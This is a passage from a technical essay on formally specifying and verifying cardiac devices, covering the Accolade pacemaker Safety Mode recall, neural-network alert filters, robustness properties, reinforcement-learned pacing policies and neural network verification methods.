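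By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the problem, according to the FDA. The agency's first recall notice had listed two deaths and 832 injuries. The injuries probably include more than the direct effects of Safety Mode, because the company had counted only 1,360 Safety Mode events by September 2025 and describes early replacement as the most common outcome. Safety Mode was rare among the roughly 1.4 million Accolade devices then in use, but it could be fatal for a patient who depends on the pacemaker.

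### Putting hardware faults into the model

The UPPAAL model has no battery and no reset. Engineers could add both without modeling the battery's chemistry, by letting a reset occur at any moment without a stated cause, as heartbeats do in the random heart model. A checker would soon return a run in which three resets within 48 hours put the pacemaker in Safety Mode. If the model also allowed a ventricular sense (VS) without a heartbeat, the checker would find the run in which muscle signals cancel every pulse. Cardiologists could then decide whether Safety Mode is an acceptable fallback for a patient with no rhythm of their own.

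This approach has limits, because if anything can fail at any time, no device satisfies any useful property. Engineers therefore have to assume that some parts keep working. A runtime enforcer, a small program that checks the device's signals as a second layer of protection, requires the same kind of assumption, since it could share the pacemaker's battery or lead. However much the model covers, the proof still assumes that the hardware and the fallback mode behave as modeled.

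## Stating what a neural network in a cardiac device must do

Manufacturers already use neural networks with implanted heart devices, mostly to sort recordings before clinic staff see them. These networks interpret voltage traces, whereas the pacing rules start from events such as VS (ventricular sense). A requirement for the network therefore has to refer to the trace itself, but nobody has a formula for which traces show a dangerous rhythm.

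### Products and prototypes

An insertable cardiac monitor is a small implant that records the heart's rhythm but doesn't pace. It uses simple rules to flag events such as a long pause or atrial fibrillation, a chaotic atrial rhythm, and many of its alerts are false. In July 2021 Medtronic (2021) announced FDA clearance for AccuRhythm, a pair of algorithms that filter alerts from its LINQ II monitor. The networks run on remote servers, not in the implant. If they classify an alert as false, clinicians don't see it. Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow*, give these validation results:

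| Alert | Test set | False alerts removed | True alerts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,856 episodes, 955 patients | 88.2% | 99.2% |
| Pause | 2,766 episodes, 382 patients | 97.4% | 100.0% |

The filter therefore hides about one true atrial fibrillation alert in 125. An earlier release removed only 74.1% of the false alerts, according to Medtronic (2023). These rates cover only episodes that the monitor had already flagged. An episode that the monitor's own rules miss never reaches the network.

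In clinics, Katapadi and colleagues found 58.5% fewer alerts that needed no action with the LINQ II than with other monitors. The devices differed as well as the software, and Medtronic employed two of the authors. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) compared the same 445 Scottish patients before and after the filter was turned on. The filter removed 1,007 of 3,516 alerts, or 28.6%. This is a share of all alerts, including true ones, so it isn't comparable with the 88.2%. Hand-written rules also let some alerts bypass the network, such as those that coincide with symptoms and atrial fibrillation lasting more than an hour. The study did not track patients' later outcomes, so it can't show whether any of the 1,007 hidden alerts mattered.

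Abbott has tested a similar filter for its Assert-IQ monitor. The filter kept every true detection and removed 72.6% of the false ones, according to *Atrial fibrillation detection performance of an insertable cardiac monitor*. Biotronik's SmartECG only labels suspect episodes and leaves them visible, so a clinician can still reject the network's label.

Networks that classify rhythms inside the implant are still prototypes, although the idea is over 30 years old. They are usually designed for the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), which delivers a shock to stop ventricular tachycardia or ventricular fibrillation, two fast rhythms that can kill. At the University of Sydney in the early 1990s, Jabri, Pickard and colleagues explored several network designs (*ANN Based Classification for Heart Defibrillators*), and Coggins, Jabri and colleagues built one as an analogue chip (*ICEG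 Morphology Classification using an Analogue VLSI Neural Network*). Leong and Jabri's system (*A low-power VLSI arrhythmia classifier*, 1995) used a decision tree for timing and a network only for the shape of the beats. The network had 10 inputs, six hidden units and four outputs. Its chip used tens of microwatts while running but averaged less than 25 nanowatts, so it must have been idle almost all the time.

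In 2022 more than 150 teams entered a contest to detect dangerous ventricular rhythms on a $10.99 circuit board. *TinyML Design Contest for Life-Threatening Ventricular Arrhythmia Detection* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. Judging by its layer sizes, the winning network has fewer than 3,000 weights. The board is only a stand-in for an implant, since even when idle it draws 60,000 times the Sydney system's average power. eeNews Europe's *Ultra low power AI for implantable medical devices* describes another prototype, which classifies heart signals within a pacemaker's power budget.

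Researchers have also proposed programs that learn to choose a device's settings. Komp, Boggaram and colleagues (2025) review how such a program could try settings on a patient and keep the ones that work, and they warn that some of the settings it tries could cause harm. As of December 2025, this approach was "still theoretical" in implants, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues, 2025).

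No approved pacemaker appears to let a neural network decide when to pace, though the evidence is mostly the absence of reports. For example, *Abbott Pacemaker Receives FDA Approval* (Hodson, 2026) describes a pacemaker approved in September 2026 and highlights its smaller size, but does not mention learned pacing.

### Why "recognise ventricular tachycardia" has no formula

"Pace within 1,000 ms" refers to events and a clock, and some definitions of arrhythmias look similar. According to *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions*, Medtronic's monitors flag a pause after three seconds and ventricular tachycardia after 16 consecutive beats above a set rate. But these definitions only work if the monitor has identified the heartbeats correctly. If it misses weak beats for three seconds, it flags a pause even though the heart never paused. The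 filter must detect these false pauses, which the three-second rule can't distinguish from real ones.

Ventricular tachycardia is harder still, because supraventricular tachycardia can be just as fast and usually doesn't need a shock. The third-placed team in the contest counted the peaks in each five-second recording and classified the recording as dangerous if the count exceeded 9.215, or about 110 beats per minute. An engineer could write this rule as a formula and verify the code against it. But this program and a similar one classified only about half of the supraventricular recordings correctly. The network with the highest detection score classified 92.31% of them correctly, but no formula describes what it should do, and its developers had only recordings that cardiologists had labelled.

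Cardiologists can disagree about a label, especially if the recording is short or noisy. Medtronic had a panel of experts label its training data, and its filter has a single class for "true/indeterminate" alerts. Jia and colleagues don't report how often the contest's cardiologists disagreed, so high scores are hard to interpret. If two experts would label 3% of recordings differently, a network that scores 99% against one expert's labels may just have learned that expert's habits and be no better than one that scores 97%.

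*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists formal specification among five challenges in proving AI systems correct. In a 2021 talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia expressed the difficulty by asking, "How do you specify 'a car'?" The problem comes from the task, so a hand-written program would have it too, as the peak counter shows. Conversely, a network whose inputs are times since the last beats, rather than voltages, can have an ordinary requirement such as "if 1,000 ms have passed, pace".

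### What a test score leaves out

The usual substitute for a definition is accuracy on labelled recordings. The contest used a score that combines two rates:

F = 5PR / (4P + R)

R is the share of dangerous recordings that the program catches, and P is the share of its alarms that are correct. The formula gives R more weight because missing a dangerous rhythm is worse than raising a false alarm. The winner scored 0.972, and the best entry on this measure scored 0.978. A program could score 0.972 by catching every dangerous rhythm but having one in eight of its alarms be false, or by raising no false alarms but missing 3.5% of dangerous rhythms. The difference would matter a great deal to a patient. P depends on how common dangerous rhythms are, and they are far rarer in daily life than in the contest data, so a larger share of alarms would be false in daily use.

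The contest had more than 38,000 recordings, but they came from only 90 people. Each recording is a five-second window that starts 0.6 seconds after the one before, so neighbouring recordings share 88% of their data. The organisers sensibly put all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set. That left 14 people for testing, so few that an uncommon condition might not appear among them at all.

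Small error rates also add up. A heart that beats 70 times a minute beats about 100,000 times a day. Suppose a network classifies every beat:

| Error rate per beat | Expected errors per day | Chance of a day without errors | Expected errors in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | practically zero | 365,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 3,650 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 99% | about 37 |

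The expected numbers hold whether or not the errors are independent, but the chance of a day without errors assumes independence, meaning that an error on one beat doesn't make an error on the next more likely.

That assumption matters a lot, because a long run of misread beats may be harmful even though a single one usually isn't. Suppose a defibrillator gives a shock only after the network has labelled 16 beats in a row as dangerous. With independent errors at 1 in 1,000, a healthy heart would practically never get a shock. Now suppose each error makes an error on the next beat 90% likely, perhaps because the lead has moved and changed the shape of every recorded beat. The network still averages 100 errors a day, but they come in about ten runs. About two of those runs reach 16 beats, so the device would give about two unnecessary shocks a day.

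Real errors probably do cluster. In the Scottish study, 7% of patients produced over 90% of the alerts. These were monitor alerts, not network errors, but they suggest that the same patients repeatedly produce difficult signals.

Testing can't easily establish the lowest rate in the table either. Even if errors were independent, a test would need about 30 million beats without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 million. A cardiologist labelling one beat per second without a break would take almost a year to label that many.

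### Requiring the same label nearby

Local robustness avoids the question of what a label means. It takes one input x₀ that the network classifies correctly and requires the same label for every input x within a distance ε:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε → f(x) = f(x₀)

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes it as the most widely studied property of neural networks. In the contest, x would be a list of 1,250 voltages. Under one common measure of distance, the condition allows each voltage to change by at most ε. The condition is precise enough for a computer to prove.

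A sensible ε is hard to choose for heart signals. Suppose a trace shows weak beats of 0.1 millivolts on a flat line. If ε is 0.1 millivolts, the flat line lies within the allowed distance, so a robust network has to give a beating heart and a stopped heart the same label. A much smaller ε avoids this but covers little more than faint noise. Delaying the beats by 20 ms would change the voltages around each sharp peak by almost the peak's full height. The delayed trace would then fall outside the smaller ε, although a cardiologist would read it as the same rhythm.

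Local robustness also covers only inputs close to the chosen ones. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that designers ideally want to understand robustness around all "relevant" inputs. Deciding which heart signals are relevant requires some of the medical knowledge that local robustness was meant to make unnecessary.

Global robustness applies to every pair of nearby inputs, but it can't require each pair to have the same label. A long series of tiny changes can turn a recording of a normal rhythm into one of ventricular fibrillation. If no tiny change could alter the label, these two recordings and all others would have the same label. A usable definition has to be looser. For example, it could require that a tiny change in the recording change the network's score for "dangerous" only slightly. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural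 Networks* (2026) uses a definition with a second limit, δ, in addition to ε. Such a property prevents sudden jumps in the score but doesn't determine where "dangerous" should begin.

In Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, the proposed alternative is semantic robustness, which measures similarity by meaning. A description s lists the important features of a situation, and a program R turns it into an input for the network. Similar descriptions must then lead to similar outputs:

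s ≈ s′ → f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Their example is a street scene with cars and pedestrians. For a heart, s could contain the rate, conduction delays and signal strength, and R could be a heart model that calculates voltages, like the Pennsylvania group's heart on a chip. A 20 ms delay would then correctly count as a small change. However, the requirement covers only traces that the heart model can produce.

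### Monotonicity

A monotonic network never changes its output in the wrong direction when an input increases. In an example from Seshia and colleagues, a loan applicant should not be refused if an otherwise identical applicant with a lower income was accepted. In a heart monitor, lengthening a pause in the heartbeat should never turn the alarm off.

This property would catch some absurd behaviour, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would also satisfy it. The property also needs an ordering of the inputs, which raw voltages don't have. Ordering them by heart rate doesn't work for tachycardia, because a supraventricular rhythm at 180 beats per minute can be less dangerous than a ventricular one at 160.

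### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues suggest starting with what the whole system should achieve. They use the example of automatic brakes in a car, where a network detects obstacles in camera images:

□(the car is moving → distance to any object > Δ)

The formula isn't about images, so nobody has to define what a car looks like. It also helps separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. In Seshia's talk, one of the network's image misclassifications was of no concern, while another was "a real hazard".

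The pacemaker formula H ∥ P ⊨ φ already has this form. If a network replaced the sensing circuit, engineers could require the ventricles to contract at least once every 1,000 ms and check this against the simulated tissue instead of the device's VS events. This requirement would be better than the original lower rate formula, which still held when chest-muscle signals cancelled every pulse in Safety Mode. But the network reads voltages, so the heart model would have to produce realistic ones. Its builders would have to decide what trace each heartbeat produces, which brings back much of the perceptual problem.

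This approach helps little with an alert filter, whose output is a diagnosis. The system requirement would be that clinicians see every true case of atrial fibrillation, but nobody can define "true". Engineers can still specify the bypass rules. For example, "The filter never hides an episode that the monitor timed at more than an hour" is an ordinary requirement, and its proof doesn't depend on the network.

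A large system also needs requirements for its parts, since a checker may not be able to handle the whole system at once. Seshia and colleagues derived constraints on a network's inputs from a system requirement, but they acknowledge that these constraints only indicate where to look for counterexamples and do not specify the network.

### Borrowing a specification

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second trained network, possibly one supplied by a regulator, as a reference in place of the missing specification. A requirement could then be that the device must detect ventricular fibrillation whenever the reference network does. This makes the requirement precise, but somebody still has to show that the reference network is right, and the only evidence for that is again its performance on labelled data.

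*Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) instead generates requirements from algorithms that experts already trust, and applies this to video streaming and internet traffic control. The decades-old detection rules in defibrillators could serve as the trusted algorithms. But researchers want networks partly because they hope to avoid those rules' mistakes, and a network that had to agree with the rules everywhere would repeat them. The method seems more promising for clear cases, such as a slow, regular rhythm that every existing algorithm treats as harmless.

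Despite these proposals, *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) finds that research still concentrates on local robustness, partly because it is often impractical or impossible to write a requirement for what a network should do. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the word "properties" instead of "specifications" because "specifications" would imply that a sufficiently general language exists for writing them. It also points to mismatches between what training optimises and what verifiers check, even for simple robustness.

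### Training data as a heart model

Jiang and colleagues verified a pacemaker against a heart model that anyone could read and object that it lacked backward conduction. A trained classifier also depends on assumptions about hearts, but they are implicit in the choice of training recordings. Seshia and colleagues point out that many theoretical guarantees about machine learning hold only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. They suggest stating this assumption explicitly, in a programming language that can describe probabilities.

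Every recording in the contest data comes from a bipolar lead in the right ventricle, so a network trained on them would have no examples of unipolar sensing. If its device switched to unipolar sensing in a fallback mode, as the Accolade pacemakers do, the network would receive chest-muscle signals unlike anything in its training data. Its test score would not measure how well it handles those signals.

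The data also contain very little atrial flutter, the rhythm that kept some pacemakers from switching modes. Jia and colleagues left it out of their accuracy results because there were fewer than 50 recordings. Because the windows overlap, that many recordings could come from about half a minute of signal.

Patients differ in ways that affect the signals. Antoun and colleagues explain that scarred heart muscle can change what the leads pick up, and that people born with heart defects may have unusual anatomy or pacing arrangements. Jia and colleagues add that rhythms with the same label look different from one patient to another, and call for a measure of how well a network works across patients. Average accuracy can hide poor performance for a small group. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of recordings from most patients but consistently misclassifies 30% from the 5% of patients with unusual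 signals. Its overall accuracy would still be about 97.5%.

The Scottish patients may have differed from those in Medtronic's validation data. Nearly all had received their monitors because of fainting, and 438 of the 445 had an older model than the LINQ II. The share of alerts removed ranged from 17% to 39% across hospitals. Alexander and colleagues suggest that local programming and connection problems contributed to this variation, but their study can't separate their effects from those of differences between patients.

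Outsiders can't easily check what the filter's training data cover. Katapadi and colleagues report that Medtronic trained its algorithms on more than a million expert-labelled electrocardiograms. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions* puts the training data at over 60,000 episodes for fast rhythms and 24,000 for pauses. The two papers could both be right if they count different things, but neither count shows what kinds of patients the data came from.

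The same analysis used Medtronic's networks, rather than cardiologists, to identify which fast rhythms and pauses were real. Between 5% and 10% of the episodes that these networks accept as real are false. A new network trained on such labels would learn these errors, and a test set labelled the same way would not reveal them.

Developers who find that the training data lacks some kinds of patients can add recordings from such patients and retrain the network. But retraining can change every weight, so the new network may behave differently for patients the old one handled well. The old test results and proofs do not apply to the new network.

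## Training a pacing policy from formal requirements

The 2007 requirements apply directly to a program that uses sensed beats and timers, rather than voltages, to decide when to pace. Researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay and the University of Colorado Boulder have used those requirements to train pacing programs by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program acts in a simulated environment, receives points for its actions, and gradually shifts toward actions that earn more. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. A policy for a single-chamber pacemaker selects one of two actions, pace or wait, at each tick of the clock.

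A person has to decide what earns points in training, and the trained program tends to exploit any loophole in those rules. *From Text to Life* (Komp, 2024), a doctoral dissertation from this project, gives an example from a puzzle about crossing a slippery frozen lake without sliding into a trap. When a "wait" action was available, a program that had ended up between two traps waited forever, so it avoided the traps but never reached the goal.

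### One requirement in three forms

A formula written for a model checker already separates right behaviour from wrong, so the group had a computer turn such formulas into the scoring rule. They chose duration calculus, a logic about stretches of time. In this logic, ⌈P⌉ means that condition P holds throughout a stretch, ℓ is the length of the stretch, ∫P is the total time for which P holds in it, and ΣP is the number of moments at which P holds. In 2021, Dole, Gupta and colleagues, in *Event-Triggered and Time-Triggered Duration Calculus for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used it to require 60 to 100 heartbeats in every minute:

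□[(ℓ = 60) → (60 ≤ Σhb ≤ 100)]

The box covers every stretch of the run, and hb is true whenever the heart beats.

The upper rate requirement is a better example of a pacemaker rule. In English, the device must not pace the ventricle until the upper rate interval (URI) has passed since the last ventricular event. Komp's dual-chamber specification expresses this in two lines:

(VP ∨ VSN) ↪url URL

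⌈VP ⇒ ¬URL⌉

VSN is a ventricular beat sensed outside the refractory period. The hooked arrow is an abbreviation meaning that each such beat or pulse switches on a signal called URL for url units of time, and that a new beat or pulse restarts the count. The second line forbids a pulse while URL is on. For an upper rate of 130 beats per minute, url is 60,000 / 130, or about 462 ms.

A reward machine is a state machine that awards points according to the history of events. For this rule it needs only three states and a clock:

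| State | What happens | Next state | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to pace | no ventricular event | free to pace | 1 |
| Free to pace | VP or VSN | waiting, clock at 0 | 1 |
| Waiting | no event, clock below 462 ms | waiting | 1 |
| Waiting | VSN | waiting, clock back at 0 | 1 |
| Waiting | clock reaches 462 ms | free to pace | 1 |
| Waiting | VP | rule broken | 0 |
| Rule broken | anything | rule broken | 0 |

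A device that never paces gets full points from this machine, so the lower rate and the other rules have to be added to it. The machine also gives no partial credit, so a pulse that comes 1 ms early loses as many points as one that comes 400 ms early.

The group's software had no clocks, so it replaced each interval with a chain of states, one per tick. At a resolution of 1 ms, the "waiting" state alone would become 462 states. Dole and colleagues also restricted the logic, duration calculus, because no algorithm can decide for every formula whether anything satisfies it. They allowed lengths to be measured only from a named event or from a whole tick of a shared clock, which is enough for pacemaker rules.

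### Learning to pace one chamber

The 2021 experiment trained a program to control a pacemaker in VVI mode. At the start of each cycle, the simulation set a random time for the heart's next beat, and a pulse from the device started a new cycle. The program's only inputs were whether the ventricle had beaten and how many points the program had earned. It had to learn the pacing interval and the refractory period from these inputs.

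The learning method, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the future points to expect from taking action a in situation s. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + λ max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the number of points just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor λ, a number below 1, makes later points count for less. The situation includes the current state of the reward machine, which serves as the program's memory of earlier beats, so the finished pacemaker would have to include that machine.

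| Refractory period (ticks) | Pacing interval (ticks) | States | Best possible probability | Probability reached | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 120 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 270 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 884 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 250,000 |
| 5 | 14 | 2,882 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5,000,000 |
| 6 | 16 | 4,360 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10,000,000 |

Each probability is the chance of meeting the whole specification. Four of the policies are as good as possible, and the fifth is useless. Its ten million training runs took under nine seconds in total, while the five million before them took almost three minutes. Each run probably broke a rule almost immediately, as happened on the largest frozen lake.

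Even 16 ticks per interval is very coarse. At 60 beats per minute, each tick lasts 62.5 ms, whereas the Pennsylvania group tested its circuit board to within 4 ms. Matching that precision would take 250 ticks.

### What "correct by construction" covers

Dole and colleagues show that a policy that earns the most points also has the best chance of meeting the requirements. A run that meets them earns an average of one point per step over the long term, and a run that doesn't earns zero, so the average over all runs is the probability of success. Because Q-learning discounts later points, this works only if λ is close enough to 1. A suitable value exists for every finite model, but the theory doesn't supply it, so an engineer has to pick one without knowing whether it is high enough. The result holds for any heart simulator that has finitely many states and whose next step depends only on the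 current state and action.

The best policy's success rate depends on the simulator. On the smallest frozen lake, the best possible policy succeeds only 78% of the time. For the pacemaker, the figure is 1.00, but only with this simulated heart. A probability of exactly one would mean that nothing this heart can do leads to a violation, which is as strong as a model checker's result. But a rhythm that the simulator never produces doesn't affect the score, however common it is in patients.

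The guarantee for the policy that training reaches is much weaker. Q-learning approaches the best policy in the limit, provided it tries every action in every situation infinitely often and α shrinks at a suitable rate. If the heart's probabilities are unknown, nobody can say in advance how many runs are enough. The failure with 16 ticks does not contradict the theorem.

Training with a random heart also covers fewer possible timings than UPPAAL does, because training only samples them. Suppose each beat falls at random on one of 16 ticks, and a hazard requires five beats in a row on particular ticks. That happens in about one in a million five-beat sequences, so a program may rarely or never encounter it during training.

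The 1.00 in the table is better evidence than this theory because a model checker calculated it for the finished policy. In 2021, Dole and colleagues wrote that their method "should not be confused with the correct-by-construction synthesis approach" and that engineers must still verify what it produces, although the same group used "correct-by-construction" in a title two years later.

### Matching the heart's own rhythm

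The later paper, *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements* (Dole, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), formalises a dual-chamber pacemaker. Komp's version of the specification has 20 named rules. Every obligation in them ends within a limited time, so it is enough to consider runs of limited length, and an algorithm can decide whether a formula is satisfiable over those runs. Each rule becomes a stopwatch automaton, a timed automaton whose clocks can pause. Combining all the automata into one was impractical, so the group ran them side by side.

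Nobody verified the complete specification, but the group tried it on a few difficult scenarios. In one, a ventricular beat occurred during the ventricular refractory period and should have restarted it. The 2023 paper presents this scenario as a success, but Komp later noticed that the period had not restarted. Komp judged the error harmless for the experiments. Still, a program rewarded according to this specification would have learned the error.

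The 2023 experiment awarded more points the closer a pulse came to the heart's natural rhythm, and none for meeting the requirements. It simulated a form of heart block in which the AV node drops every third beat. A standard pacemaker supplies the missing ventricular beat when its timer runs out, which in this simulation was 15 ticks after the atrial beat. The heart's own beats came sooner, after 7 ticks in one stretch, and patients can feel the irregularity. Dole and colleagues relaxed the specification so that the device could pace at any time during the AV interval, and trained a policy to choose when.

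The simulated heart sped up or slowed down at random, with a 10% chance of each, and the program received the last ten AV intervals as input. The policy learned to pace two ticks after the missing beat was due. In one example, the atrium beat at tick 884, the ventricle failed to beat at 891, and the pulse came at 893. The reward enforced this delay so that the heart could beat on its own first. When the natural delay was 6 ticks, the pulse came 9 ticks after the atrial beat instead of 8, because a pulse at 8 would have broken the upper rate rule. The standard pacemaker paced 15 ticks after the atrial beat throughout its run of 5,000 time points, whatever the heart rate.

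In this experiment the formal requirements acted as a shield, a program that blocks any action that would break a rule. The learned policy often selected pacing right after an atrial beat, during the blanking period, and the shield blocked it. So only the policy and shield together can be called "correct by construction", provided the specification is right and the shield enforces it.

The benefit of learning is also uncertain. A few lines of ordinary code could store the last natural AV delay and pace two ticks after it. Komp argues that a learned policy can react faster to changes in heart rate than a running average, but neither the paper nor the dissertation compares the policy with such code. Relaxing the rules also creates work because, as Komp points out, the designer has to make sure that no combination of the newly permitted timings can harm the patient.

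Komp acknowledges a more basic problem with the VVI experiment. Training a program to copy a verified automaton has "limited utility" because engineers can run the automaton itself in the device. When the requirements determine the right action in every situation, a learned policy can at best reproduce it, so learning is useful only where they leave a choice, such as the timing of the missing beat.

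### Reward machines with clocks

*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) addresses two limitations of the 2021 method, its chains of ticks and its all-or-nothing points. Its timed reward machines have clocks, and the program can choose how long to wait before acting. Designers can also attach any reward or penalty to a state or transition, so a pacemaker could lose many more points for a very late pulse than for a slightly late one.

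Graded points should make learning easier, but maximizing them no longer guarantees that the policy meets the requirements. If a comfortable rhythm is worth enough points, the highest-scoring policy may occasionally violate a requirement to achieve it. The designer would have to show that this can't happen with the chosen point values.

Clocks make the machine shorter to write, but the learning problem is still large. With time in whole units, Q-learning needs separate entries for each combination of clock values, and three clocks that each count to 1,000 ms have about a billion combinations. To learn more from each step, Roy and colleagues also calculate the rewards the machine would have given with nearby clock values and other delays, and train on those results. This consistently raised the scores in their experiments, which used standard test problems such as a simulated taxi, not a pacemaker.

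Roy and colleagues prove that Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy when time is measured in whole numbers. In continuous time, an optimal policy may not exist. For example, if a rule requires a wait of more than zero and every moment of waiting lowers the score, any wait can be improved by shortening it. The Pennsylvania group's code translation had the same difficulty with conditions such as "more than 850 ms". Roy and colleagues settle for policies that come close to the best score.

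### Learning the requirements from examples

All of this assumes that somebody can write the requirements correctly in a formal language, which is hard. Komp asked ChatGPT 4.0 to write a temporal logic formula for the order of tools in cataract surgery. The formula allowed surgeries that never use the forceps that hold the eye still, and it applied "always" to a sequence that should happen once. That model is old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models, but somebody still has to check any formula a model writes.

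Heart specialists are used to spotting abnormal pacing in a recording. *Show, Don't Tell* (Komp, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes learning the reward machine from recordings that these specialists have labelled as good or bad. A neural network uses the most recent steps to classify the last action as correct or incorrect, and its output serves as the reward for training a dual-chamber pacemaker.

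The group generated 11,000 recordings with a simulated heart and the automaton from the 2023 specification. The automaton stood in for the expert, so no clinician labelled the recordings. The simulated heart was healthy, had one of four rhythm problems, or beat at random. The bad recordings had pulses missing or added at random. The group generated no good recordings for complete AV block because they would all have been identical. The recordings consisted of clean events, so the network did not have to detect heartbeats in a noisy voltage trace.

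Komp and colleagues tried two kinds of network with windows of 20, 30, 50 and 100 steps. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of errors caught and has a maximum of 1. A recurrent network, which processes the steps in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones, scored 0.95 to 0.96 with every window. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.85 with 20 steps and 0.78 with 100.

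They then trained eight pacemakers, one for each combination of network and window. In tests under the six heart conditions, they counted 6,045 atrial and 4,690 ventricular pulses and found none wrong or missing. The paper gives the total length of these tests as 350,000 steps, or about 2.75 hours, although the rows of its table add up to 300,000 steps. Komp's dissertation reports a longer test of two million steps without an error and equates it to 56 days. At the step length implied by the paper, about 28 ms, that test would last 16 hours.

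Surprisingly, even the less accurate networks produced a good pacemaker, probably because their errors were scattered. If a network misclassifies an action in some recordings but not in most, the correct classifications outweigh the errors over thousands of repetitions. A network that always made the same error in a particular situation would train the policy to take the wrong action there, but could still have an excellent F1 score.

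The task was also smaller than it sounds. Komp and colleagues recorded how each trained pacemaker behaved and got the same state machine of about 20 states every time. Eight yes-or-no signals define a state, including whether the current interval is still running and whether each chamber is in its blanking or refractory period. So ordinary code apparently still ran the timers, and the policy learned what to do when they ended. The state machine is small enough for a pacemaker designer to inspect completely, but it contains only situations that occurred during the recording.

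### What a learned specification loses

A cardiologist can read "462 ms" and object that it is wrong for a patient, but the recurrent network has no such number to review. Engineers could still try to prove that a pacemaker satisfies the network, but the proof would show only that this one network classifies everything the pacemaker does as acceptable.

The network also learns what counts as correct pacing entirely from its examples. The six conditions did not include endless loop tachycardia, in which every pulse obeys the basic timing rules, and the bad recordings contained only misplaced or missing pulses. A network trained on them would probably classify each pulse in the loop as correct. If the automaton that generated the recordings still had the refractory error that Komp found, the network would have learned to treat that error as correct too.

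The network's window of a hundred steps covers about 2.8 seconds, which limits what the network can represent. Boston Scientific's algorithm for stopping endless loops waits for 16 repeats. These take 6.4 seconds at 150 beats per minute, so no network in this study could determine whether a device had followed the algorithm, though a written rule could do so with one counter.

Human labels would remove the dependence on the automaton but introduce disagreements between experts. If two cardiologists label the same kind of pulse differently, training produces some mixture of their opinions and leaves no record that they disagreed. With a formula, readers can see which interpretation its author chose.

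When Komp and colleagues inspected the learned state machine, two of its transitions looked wrong. In one, the device paced the atrium although it had just sensed a ventricular beat, and in the other it paced the ventricle just after sensing an atrial beat. They needed the written requirements to judge these transitions, and concluded that both were acceptable because the interval had ended and any further delay would have violated the specified lower rate.

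## Proving properties of a trained network and of the loop around it

A designer can read a state machine with 20 states from start to finish, but not the thousands of weights in a neural network. A neural network verifier is a program that instead calculates limits on the network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. Such a proof covers a single pass through the network, but a patient needs the device to stay safe over years of measurements and responses. Two studies from 2026 linked single-pass proofs to safety over time for a device that doses an antibiotic, and their proof shares much with the pacemaker proofs.

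### Bounding an output over a region

Take a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

Suppose x1 lies between 0.6 and 0.8, x2 lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and y must be at least 0.1. Testing can't prove that this requirement always holds because the region contains infinitely many pairs of inputs.

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The difference x1 − x2 is at least 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and at most 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so h1 lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.2. Therefore y is at least 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. This bound is correct but too weak, because it combines the smallest h1, which requires x1 = 0.6, with the largest h2, which requires x1 = 0.8. No single input can have both values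 of x1. In a network with many layers, this slack builds up from one layer to the next.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If x1 + x2 is at most 1, then h2 is inactive (zero) and y = x1 − x2, which is at least 0.2. If x1 + x2 is more than 1, then h2 is active and y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1 − 2·x2. Since x2 is at most 0.4, y is again at least 0.2. The two cases together prove the requirement for every input in the region. The bound is exact, because x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4 give y = 0.2.

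An option between these two avoids splitting, so it takes less computation. For s between −0.2 and 0.2, max(0, s) never exceeds the straight line 0.5·s + 0.1. Replacing h2 with this line gives y ≥ 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 0.4, which is at least 0.1. This bound is just enough to prove the requirement, but it would not prove that y is at least 0.15.

Branch and bound combines these steps. The verifier first calculates a bound for the whole region. If the bound is too weak to prove the requirement, the verifier picks a unit that could be active or inactive and splits the region into two cases. It then bounds each case, drops those it has proved, and splits the rest again. It also searches for inputs that violate the requirement. The result is a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout leaves the question open.

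### Why the cost can explode

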